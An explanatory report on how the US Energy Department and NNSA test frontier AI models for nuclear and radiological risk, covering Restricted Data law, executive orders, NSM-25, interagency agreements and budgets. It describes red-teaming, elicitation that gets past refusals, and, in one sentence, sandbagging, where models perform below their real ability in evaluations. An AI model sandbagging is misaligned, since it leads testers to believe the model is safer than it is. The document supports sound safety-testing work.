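# How the US Energy Department Tests AI Models for Nuclear and Radiological Risk

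## Why nuclear questions about AI go to the Energy Department

The US Department of Energy tests whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It does so mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The companies that build the models run their own safety tests for this and many other dangers, but they cannot judge whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets because they may not know the secrets.

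If a chatbot produces a page of text about weapon design, most of it may come from physics textbooks, while one sentence matches a fact that the government has kept secret for decades. Only a reader who already knows that fact will notice. If the company's staff ask a thousand questions and see nothing alarming, the model may contain no dangerous information, or the staff may have failed to recognize it. They could also mistake a confident but wrong answer for a real secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that the sensitivity of weapons information makes these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate. It turned to NNSA in 2024 for that reason.

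### The department, NNSA and the laboratories

Nuclear weapons are an older part of the Energy Department's work than the power plants and oil reserves most people connect it with. The department's *Nuclear Security* page traces its weapons work to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and describes the department as the only part of the US government responsible for designing and delivering nuclear weapons since then. The department itself dates from 1977 and inherited the job from earlier agencies. It supplies the warheads for the missiles, bombers and submarines that the armed forces operate.

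Congress established NNSA in 2000, and its head is also an under secretary of the department. Besides its work on the stockpile, the agency supplies the Navy with nuclear propulsion, works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction abroad, and responds to nuclear and radiological emergencies. It also helps the government prepare for, prevent and respond to incidents in which a terrorist or other non-state actor has a nuclear or radiological device. That last mission matters for AI testing because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a bomb is unlikely to be copying a modern American warhead. A tester therefore needs to know what an outsider might try as well as how the stockpile works, and NNSA employs people who study both.

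Much of the Energy Department's detailed nuclear knowledge is in its laboratories. According to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, NNSA's federal employees oversee about 59,000 contractor employees at eight government-owned sites. Three of those sites, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are primarily responsible for weapons design. NNSA's *Locations* page says Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the safety and reliability of the nuclear explosives package, while Sandia is responsible for specialized nonnuclear components and for systems engineering across all US weapons. Private contractors run all three. Many of the people who could grade an AI model's answers are therefore contractor employees rather than civil servants, and they differ from an AI company's staff in their clearance and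 in what they have worked on.

The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive testing since 1992. According to GAO, the laboratories now assess weapons using supercomputer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records of old underground tests. The country's knowledge of how weapons behave is therefore held in computer codes, test data and a specialized workforce, nearly all within this system. An AI company would have few places to get a second opinion. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which Congress requested, found that states control almost all nuclear weapons design expertise.

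The department is also a large user of AI. The Department of Energy's *AI* page describes AI models that speed up weapons simulations, and says NNSA is exploring AI across the whole life of a weapon, from discovering new materials to manufacturing and surveillance. As a result, NNSA has staff who understand both the physics and the software. NNSA, which tests commercial models for dangerous nuclear ability, also has its own reasons to want AI that is good at nuclear work.

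### The legal authority over nuclear secrets

Restricted Data is the legal category for secret information on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry follows the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 in defining it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies it or removes it under a procedure in the Act.

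The Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), a brochure for people with clearances, states that only the department may make the initial determination that information is Restricted Data, and only the department may declassify it. Agencies classify most other government secrets under an executive order that provides for automatic declassification. Restricted Data documents are exempt from automatic declassification, so a secret from the 1950s can still be secret today. The department's Office of Classification must review any document that may contain Restricted Data before anyone publishes it.

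The Energy and Defense Departments jointly control a related category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. It covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as the size of the stockpile and where weapons are stored. But the questions that worry AI testers most are about how weapons work and how states produce the material for them, and the Energy Department alone controls that information.

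Other possible testers therefore depend on the Energy Department. The Commerce Department has an AI testing body, founded as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its staff may know a great deal about testing models, but they could not decide on their own authority that a model's answer contained Restricted Data. An AI company can't solve the problem by hiring a retired weapons designer to read transcripts and say what is secret, because unauthorized disclosure is subject to administrative and criminal sanctions, as the notice on the front of every Restricted Data document warns. The same law limits what NNSA can tell a company about the company's own model.

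The White House followed this division when it assigned the work in 2024. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) reports that President Biden directed the department in a memorandum to lead, through NNSA, the government's testing of the most capable AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. For chemical and biological threats, he asked the department only to coordinate assessments across the government.

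### Two kinds of device, and the material they need

Title 22 of the U.S. Code defines a nuclear explosive device as any device, assembled or not, designed to instantly release more nuclear energy from special nuclear material than the energy released by exploding one pound of TNT. This threshold is far below the yield of real weapons, so the definition covers crude or failed bombs as well as working ones.

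The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is obtaining special nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of nuclear material, defines the term in *Special Nuclear Material* as plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in certain isotopes. The NRC says the government controls these substances because, in concentrated form, they could be the main ingredients of a nuclear explosive. National governments hold nearly all weapons-usable material. According to the National Academies, a terrorist group that wanted a nuclear bomb would therefore need a government's complicity, a failure of its controls or its collapse.

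An AI model can supply text but not plutonium. Any assessment of how much AI adds to nuclear danger has to account for that limit, and experts disagree about how much weapons knowledge is worth to someone without the material. The limit is less reassuring when the threat is a government, which may be able to produce material, than when it is a small group. Information may also affect the search for material. The National Academies committee called the amount of technical information online a worrisome development because it could encourage groups to start looking.

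A radiological dispersal device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the best-known type, the dirty bomb, uses a conventional explosive such as dynamite, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* explains. Such a device does far less harm than a nuclear weapon, but it is easier to make because hospitals and industry use radioactive materials every day. The National Academies judged that terrorists would be more likely to choose a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon. NNSA's task covers both nuclear and radiological devices, but scarcity of material is a much smaller obstacle to making radiological ones.

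### The words that testers use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Claude 3 Sonnet was a frontier model when NNSA began testing it in 2024, but it is now far behind. A test result therefore applies to one model at one date, and a reassuring result for an old model provides little evidence about its successors.

In red-teaming, experts try to get a system to do what it should not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, this often means finding inputs that cause bad behavior. On a nuclear red team, weapons specialists might question a chatbot as a proliferator would, then compare its answers with what they know.

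Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what that person could do without it. If a group of students solves six problems out of ten with a library and a search engine, and seven when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is one problem, even if the chatbot alone could solve nine. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as a test that compares people who have the model with people who have some baseline, such as the internet without AI. A red team that extracts a correct answer has shown that the model can give it, but has not yet measured how much the answer would help someone do harm.

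People use the word "uplift" loosely, which can mislead readers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. RAND, a research organization, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. In that last sense, a company could report low uplift for a model that helps people a great deal if the previous version helped them nearly as much.

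*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' written safety policies, faults one developer whose policy carefully defines a threshold but doesn't explain, step by step, how crossing it would lead to harm. The threshold is significantly more help than internet search and other existing tools offer. The omission is serious for nuclear weapons, since one of the steps is getting the nuclear material.

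Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Without it, a test may measure the tester's effort more than the model's ability. A model that fails a question asked once and plainly may answer it when the tester rephrases it, splits it into parts or connects the model to a program that does calculations. Models can also perform below their real ability in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so anyone reading a reassuring test result needs to know how hard the testers tried.

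A classifier is a separate AI system that labels conversations, in this case as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier to an email spam filter. Red-teaming and uplift studies examine what a model can do, usually under test conditions, while a classifier sorts the public's actual conversations with the model as they happen. The classifier doesn't change the model's abilities, so a company may want one whether or not the tests have found anything.

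### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI. Among many other things, it directs the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating AI models, including for nuclear threats.
- April 2024: NNSA begins red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs the national security memorandum on AI known as NSM-25, which gives NNSA the lead on nuclear and radiological testing.
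- 14 November 2024: Anthropic makes the NNSA tests public.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order. NSM-25 stays in force.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames AISI as CAISI.
- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI a leading part in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with other agencies.
- 21 August 2025: Anthropic announces the classifier that it built with NNSA and the national laboratories, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports.
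- February 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs a new national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.

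## The 2023 executive order on AI

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, assigned federal agencies tasks on subjects from visas to robocalls. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Its main instruction on nuclear risk, a single paragraph in section 4.1(b), gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to draw up a plan for testing AI models and start carrying it out.

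### The plan for tools and testbeds

The plan had to cover model evaluation tools and AI testbeds. The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". In practice, it can be a group of computers at a national laboratory where staff run a model and record its answers. The order does not define an evaluation tool, but the term would naturally cover a set of questions, a guide for grading the answers, or software that asks the questions and grades the answers. Without a way to grade the answers, a laboratory may learn little about nuclear risk from running a model.

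Biden's order required the department to develop tools to evaluate, at a minimum, whether AI could generate outputs that may represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats or hazards. Radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, are not on the list. The department could still test for them, since the list was only a minimum and "nuclear" can be read broadly, but that paragraph of the order did not clearly require it to.

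The wording of section 4.1(b) also concerns what a model can produce, which is easier to test than what a person could do with it. A tool that checks a chatbot's answers for dangerous weapons information would satisfy the section. An uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a task, would go further than the order requires.

The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, meaning models somewhat better than those available at the time. If the best model of 2023 had answered 90 out of 100 test questions correctly, its successors could gain only ten points, however much more they knew, so testers would need harder questions ready in advance. In nuclear testing, harder questions are probably more likely to involve secrets.

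The Secretary had to use existing solutions where possible and consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators as appropriate. The department could do this work only to guard against the listed threats, and it also had to develop "model guardrails" that reduce them. The order doesn't define a guardrail, but the term usually means anything that keeps a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier. The department doesn't own the models that the public uses. It could design a guardrail and offer it to a company, but section 4.1(b) gave it no power to make the company install it.

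### Which models, and what counts as red-teaming

The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" includes a reference to radiological weapons. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), works in a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's first example is making it much easier for non-experts to create, obtain or use a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon.

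A model meets the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even if its maker has added safeguards. A chatbot that refuses every question about weapons may therefore still qualify. To find out, testers need to do serious elicitation, which means getting past the refusals or retraining the model.

The phrase "non-experts" fits a terrorist group better than a government. A model that saved a state's trained weapons designers a year of work would not lower the barrier for non-experts, but it could still qualify under the order, which gives lowering that barrier only as an example of a serious risk.

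Section 4.1(b) does not use the term "dual-use foundation model". The definition matters mainly for a separate rule that required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. Nobody can tell whether a new model meets the definition without testing it, so the White House used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

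The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It describes this testing as "often" done in a controlled environment and with developers, and "most often" by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Those phrases describe common practice, so the definition requires only that the testing be structured and look for flaws. Testers need not be independent of the company, hold a security clearance or know anything about weapons. A company's own staff could meet the definition by asking a chatbot a prepared list of questions to find flaws.

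### The department's other tasks

Energy also had a part in the following provisions. The dates are counted from the day Biden signed.

| Section | What the order called for | Energy's part | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Guidelines for safe AI and for red-teaming, benchmarks for harmful capabilities, testing environments | Coordinates with Commerce, which leads | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.2(b) | Technical conditions for the reporting rule | Advises Commerce | No date |
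| 4.3(a) | Assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Assesses the energy sector | 28 January 2024, then yearly |
| 4.4(a) | Evaluation of how people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Advises Homeland Security, which leads, and supplies experts | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(b) | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar products | Advises the White House science office | 27 April 2024 |
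| 4.7 | Guidelines for security reviews of federal data that could aid such weapons, then the reviews | Advises on the guidelines, reviews its own data | 26 July 2024; reviews 180 days after the guidelines |
| 5.2(b) | Pilot program to train 500 researchers by 2025 | Leads, with the National Science Foundation | 27 February 2024 |
| 5.2(g) | Report on AI and the electric grid, tools for building scientific models, work on climate risks, wider partnerships to use the department's computers and testbeds, a coordinating office | Leads | 27 April 2024 |
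| 9(c) | Research network on privacy technology | Works with the National Science Foundation | 27 February 2024 |
| 11(c) | Global AI research agenda | Works with the State Department and the US Agency for International Development | 29 October 2024 |
| 12 | White House AI Council | The Secretary is a member | No date |

Section 4.4(a) comes closest to calling for an assessment of how much danger AI adds, and it required a report to the President. But Biden put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of that work and told it to focus particularly on biological weapons. The Energy Department led the development of tests of AI models for nuclear risk but had no matching duty to report the results.

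### What the order left open

Section 4.1(b) contains no instruction on classified testing, so the department could have complied with unclassified tests alone. The definition of a testbed is also hard to reconcile with classified testing, because outsiders can't inspect or repeat the tests.

Biden's order required companies under the reporting rule to describe their training work, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their own red-teaming. It did not require any company to give the department a model to test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that housed AISI, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies' reports had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, a list that did not include nuclear weapons.

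The order provided no money. The department had to carry out its plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed, and Congress decides those. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, quotes the department's budget request for fiscal year 2025 on its page *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. In the request, the department sought an increase for counterterrorism and counterproliferation that included red-teaming of open-source and industry AI systems. This is evidence that the department wanted money for the work, but it doesn't show whether Congress provided any.

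A much larger AI program, the department's Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology initiative, was also waiting for Congress. The department still described it as a proposal at a September 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorize it. Under their version, the laboratories would have verified the safety of new language models and run a program to evaluate security risks.

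The order did not set a threshold at which a model would count as a nuclear danger, or specify what would happen if a model reached it.

### What the department did

NNSA was working on the problem within weeks of the order, and perhaps before it. Helena Fu told a House committee on 13 December 2023 that NNSA's laboratories were assessing how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear threat devices (*Testimony of Helena Fu*, 2023). NNSA was also working with industry to analyze model outputs, with possible safeguards in mind, but Fu did not name any companies.

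Fu directed the new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which met the requirement in section 5.2(g) for an office to coordinate AI work across the department and its 17 laboratories. It opened in December 2023, according to the department's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), about four months before the deadline. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) still listed the office in September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked the order.

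NNSA's leaders described the nuclear work in general terms. In February 2024, the agency's administrator, Jill Hruby, said the order required safeguards to keep AI from becoming "a proliferation pathway for weapons of mass destruction" (*NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at the 2024 Nuclear Deterrence Summit*, 2024). In May, a month after NNSA began testing Claude, Hruby and Adams (2024) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the agency was red-teaming AI models for proliferation risks. These statements are good evidence that testing had started, but they don't show how many models NNSA tested or how thoroughly.

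On 26 July 2024, 270 days after the signing, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that agencies had reported completing every 270-day task. It said the Energy Department had "developed and expanded" testbeds and model evaluation tools, but did not mention the plan the order had called for or any guardrails. It referred only to risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security, and did not mention nuclear weapons.

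The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) went further on 30 October, reporting that the department had already used its testbeds and tools to test models' risk to nuclear security. It gives no model, method or result, and again no guardrails. A reader therefore cannot judge whether the department's tools met the order's standard of assessing the next generation of models.

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Some handle classified data. Teams use testbeds for red-teaming, and the department was working with other agencies on testing for risks that include weapons of mass destruction. But many of the machines are for testing new kinds of computer chip. The department had been building testbeds for decades, and the order encouraged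 it to reuse them. The number of testbeds is therefore a poor measure of how much the department tested AI models for nuclear risk.

The record on the other tasks is also mixed. MeriTalk's *DoE Unveils Risks for AI Use in Energy Sectors* reported that the department published a summary of AI's risks and benefits for energy infrastructure on the day the White House declared all the 180-day actions complete. By October 2024, the privacy research network existed and the department had issued its reports on AI and the grid. The training of 500 researchers was still under way, according to the White House.

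### The agreement with the Commerce Department

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with Commerce covers two of the gaps in the order, classified testing and access to models. The Energy Department's under secretary for science signed it on 22 July 2024, Hruby on 16 August and the director of NIST on 22 August. It therefore took effect two months before NSM-25 formally gave NNSA the lead on nuclear and radiological testing.

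The two departments divided the work by subject and by secrecy:

- **Nuclear and radiological threats:** Energy leads both classified and unclassified evaluations.
- **Chemical and biological threats:** Commerce leads the unclassified evaluations. Energy performs both classified and unclassified ones.
- **Cyberattacks, AI autonomy and loss of control:** Commerce leads the unclassified evaluations.

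The Energy Department would test models before and after release. It could brief Commerce Department staff on classified findings if they had the right clearance and a need to know. These provisions go well beyond section 4.1(b) of the order because they name radiological threats and provide for classified tests.

Commerce took on negotiating with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. This gave companies one main point of contact and meant Energy did not have to negotiate with each of them separately. On 29 August, a week after the last signature, AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement does not mention the Energy Department or give the terms that would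 determine whether NNSA could use the same access.

Under the memorandum, each department pays its own costs, and neither promised the other funds or staff. The agreement isn't legally binding, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. It also cannot compel a company to cooperate, so if a developer refused access, Commerce could only keep negotiating.

The departments had planned to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing, but took more than two months. The Department of Energy's press release, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), presented classified tests of chemical and biological risks as a main focus. It did not mention nuclear tests, although the agreement assigned them more clearly than anything the two departments had written before. One likely reason for the omission is that the chemical and biological work was new and shared, while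 nuclear testing already belonged to NNSA.

According to NNSA, AISI set up a taskforce in November 2024 for joint testing and research on subjects including radiological and nuclear security. The Department of Commerce listed the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories among the first members.

The memorandum refers to the executive order but is based on the two departments' own powers under existing law, so revoking the order did not by itself end the memorandum. It lasts five years, until August 2029, unless either department withdraws.

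## The 2024 national security memorandum

The agreement between the Energy and Commerce Departments was voluntary for both. On 24 October 2024, President Biden ordered much of the same arrangement in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. A national security memorandum directs federal agencies but has no force over private companies, and agencies have to carry it out with whatever money Congress gives them.

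Most of NSM-25 is about getting the military and intelligence agencies to use AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that safety testing would speed up adoption because officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That reasoning fits an agency deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but it is less relevant to nuclear testing, which addresses what someone outside the government might do with one.

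*Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that a companion framework bars agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule limits the government's own use of AI. The provisions on testing companies' models are in section 3.3 of the memorandum.

### Who tests what

Biden made AISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, the government's main point of contact with AI companies. AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models that act on their own, and other risks. The memorandum excludes nuclear risk from AISI's tests, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

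The Energy Department would therefore be responsible for even a test that used only questions from published textbooks, if the subject was nuclear. The parenthesis omits radiological risk, but section 3.3(f) assigns both nuclear and radiological risk to the department, as its agreement with Commerce had done in August.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects secret government networks, took on classified tests of whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. AISI kept the unclassified cyber tests, so two agencies would examine the same danger. NNSA handles both the classified and unclassified nuclear tests, so one group of specialists can decide which questions to ask openly and which to keep secret, but no other agency produces results to compare with theirs.

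AISI still had a part in nuclear testing. Every agency that tested a model had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, as far as classification rules allowed. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would be the main channel for warning the developer. A warning about a nuclear answer might pass from a weapons laboratory to NNSA, then to AISI, and then to the company. The company might learn that its model had a problem without learning which answer prompted the warning.

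AISI also had to write guidance for companies on measuring dangerous abilities. The required topics included biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but not nuclear weapons, so the guidance might not help a company design its own nuclear tests.

A senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for AISI, according to CSIS. The memorandum did not give AISI or NNSA any power to demand a model. The law firm Covington notes in its summary that other agencies' classified tests are also voluntary.

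### What NNSA had to build

Section 3.3(f)(iii), the main nuclear instruction, gave the Energy Department 120 days to "seek to develop" a way to test rapidly and systematically whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to act mainly through NNSA and coordinate closely with AISI and NSA. The matching instruction on cyber testing required NSA to develop its capability, not just seek to develop it.

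The department needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests. For an unclassified test, staff can send questions to a model over the internet, like any other customer. For a classified test, the model has to run inside a secure government facility, because typing a secret into a company's system would disclose it.

Biden specified that the tests could use Restricted Data and "relevant classified threat information". With Restricted Data, a grader can tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Threat information is presumably intelligence about what foreign governments and terrorist groups know or have tried. It would help testers choose questions, because a model is more worrying if it supplies a step that a hostile program is missing than if it repeats information the program already has.

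The department also had to create and regularly update automated evaluations, in which a program gives a model a set of questions and scores the replies. Staff can run these tests on every new model at little cost. Testing better models requires harder questions, but changing the questions makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

Automated tests cover only the questions their writers thought of, so the memorandum also requires an interface for "human-led red-teaming", which would let specialists question a model themselves. A weapons designer who gets a half-correct answer can rephrase the question or ask for the reasoning behind it. The interface would have to work inside a secure facility and be usable by people who know a lot about weapons but perhaps little about AI.

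Finally, the department needed the technical and legal means to move models into these facilities quickly and securely. Moving a model means copying its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The memorandum covers models from three sources, which raise different difficulties:

- **Government models:** An agency already controls these, but it may have trained them on secret information, which the laboratory would then have to protect.
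- **Open-weight models:** The developer has published the weights, so NNSA can download them without negotiating for access. But so can everyone else, and the developer cannot recall the copies if a test finds something dangerous.
- **Proprietary models:** NNSA needs the company's agreement. The weights are among the company's most valuable secrets, and the memorandum itself lists them among the items that foreign spies want. A company would want to know who could handle the weights, how the laboratory would guard them and when it would delete them.

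A classified test of a proprietary model thus requires the government and the company to trust each other with secret information. Biden left the agencies and companies to work out the terms.

### The 30-day limit for a first evaluation

Within 180 days, the department had to start using this capability to evaluate frontier models. It had to finish a model's initial evaluation within 30 days of the model becoming available to NNSA "at an appropriate classification level".

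The 30 days therefore start when NNSA has the model in a form it can test, which may be long after the public gets it. If a company releases a model on 1 March and NNSA has it running on a classified system on 10 June, an evaluation finished on 10 July would be on time, although the public would have been using the model for more than four months. If the company instead gave NNSA the model two weeks before release, the evaluation would still be due after the release, and the memorandum does not require the company to wait for it.

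The limit applies only to frontier models, which the memorandum defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments. A model can stop meeting this definition because better ones appear, even though it still contains just as much information about weapons. A specialized model trained on nuclear engineering might never meet it. NNSA could test such models but had no deadline for doing so.

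The evaluations had to cover a model's nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications". The memorandum does not define these words. Knowledge probably means the facts a model can state, and capabilities the tasks it can do, such as a calculation. "Implications" is broader than anything in the 2023 order's testing provision, which was about what a model could output. Testers could use it to consider how much an answer would matter to a group with no nuclear material, though the memorandum does not require an uplift study.

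NNSA had to test each model without significant modifications and, "as appropriate", with fine-tuning or other changes that could improve its performance. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can teach a model about a subject or undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Testing the unmodified model shows roughly what an ordinary customer could get from it. Testing the fine-tuned model comes closer to showing what a determined group could get if it had the weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

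The choice of training material affects what the second result means. If testers fine-tuned a model on public physics papers, they would learn what an outsider could do with the same papers. If they used Restricted Data, the model might score much higher, but a terrorist group could not repeat the training without that data. The laboratory would also have to guard the modified model, since AI systems can reveal parts of their training data, a risk the memorandum mentions elsewhere. NSM-25 leaves these choices to the department.

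### The yearly assessment to the President

Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, the department had to send the President an assessment through the national security adviser. It had to contain:

1. a short summary of the findings of each evaluation from the previous 12 months;
2. a recommendation on whether any problems needed corrective action;
3. a short statement on whether the scientific tools and methods behind the evaluations were adequate.

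The corrective action could include steps to prevent unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. This wording suggests that the drafters had considered what to do if a commercial model revealed nuclear secrets. But the process ended with a recommendation to the President. Like the 2023 order, the memorandum set no level of danger that would require action and gave the department no power over the companies.

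The statement on methods matters most when the findings are reassuring. But the memorandum had the department judge its own methods and did not provide for an outside reviewer. It also did not require a public version or a copy for Congress.

AISI had to send the President a similar yearly report on its own tests, starting on the same date. Where AISI had recommended fixes, it also had to report how well they worked, which the Energy Department's assessment did not have to cover.

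### Chemical and biological tests

The government had made less progress on classified chemical and biological tests, so the instructions were more modest. The Energy and Homeland Security Departments and AISI had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for future tests. The Energy Department then had until day 270 to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run the tests. The roadmap had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons. This is a particular danger in biology, where testing whether a model's instructions work could involve making something harmful.

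### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NSM-25 does not mention a taskforce of that name, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as putting the memorandum's approach into practice. The first members came from the Departments of Defense (including NSA), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health.

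The taskforce included ten Energy Department laboratories, among them all three weapons laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Members were to develop new tests and assess risks together, and to red-team models. Nuclear and radiological security was one of the taskforce's subjects, along with cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

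Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent a research psychologist and the head of its generative AI work to the taskforce. The psychologist, Jessica Baweja, said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment (PNNL 2024). Weapons designers may lack the skill to do such evaluations. A taskforce could help NNSA borrow testing methods from people who work on other dangers, while the Energy Department kept the lead on nuclear questions.

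TRAINS continued after AISI was renamed CAISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST reports this growth but gives no test results.

### Deadlines after Biden left office

Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the 2024 presidential election. Every deadline for the nuclear work fell after President Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

| Days after signing | Date | What was due |
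|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | NNSA's testing capability; NSA's classified cyber testing |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | The Energy Department's first evaluations under the 30-day limit; AISI's tests of at least two frontier models |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | The Energy Department's first yearly assessment and its chemical and biological pilot project |

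The day after the signing, McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that the next administration would decide how to carry out most of the memorandum. Shaw (2025) observed in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Liang thought some parts might survive because AISI had bipartisan support. Covington also saw possible continuity with Trump's first-term AI orders.

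Trump revoked the 2023 executive order but left NSM-25 in force, so the deadlines still applied. The revocation left some of the memorandum's terms unsettled because their definitions came from the order. One was "dual-use foundation model", the term used in AISI's duty to warn developers. The nuclear evaluations depended less on the order because NSM-25 contains its own definition of a frontier model.

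### What is publicly known about compliance

NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude since April 2024, so it had some ability to test models before the memorandum. Public evidence of what it built afterwards is indirect and comes mostly from budget documents.

The Trump administration kept the task. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), which explains the department's funding request to Congress, lists "timely evaluations" of frontier models as a priority and repeats the memorandum's phrase about knowledge, capabilities and implications. NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science program, which studies terrorist devices and stolen foreign weapons, leads the work. The department wanted the program to maintain a "repeatable framework" for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability.

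The Nuclear Threat Science program received $148 million in fiscal year 2025. The department asked for $190.5 million for 2026, but Congress provided $148 million again, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The department then asked for $200.1 million for 2027, partly to inform officials about the effects of open-source and proprietary AI models. These sums cover all of the program's work, with no separate figure for AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the flat budget delayed the testing.

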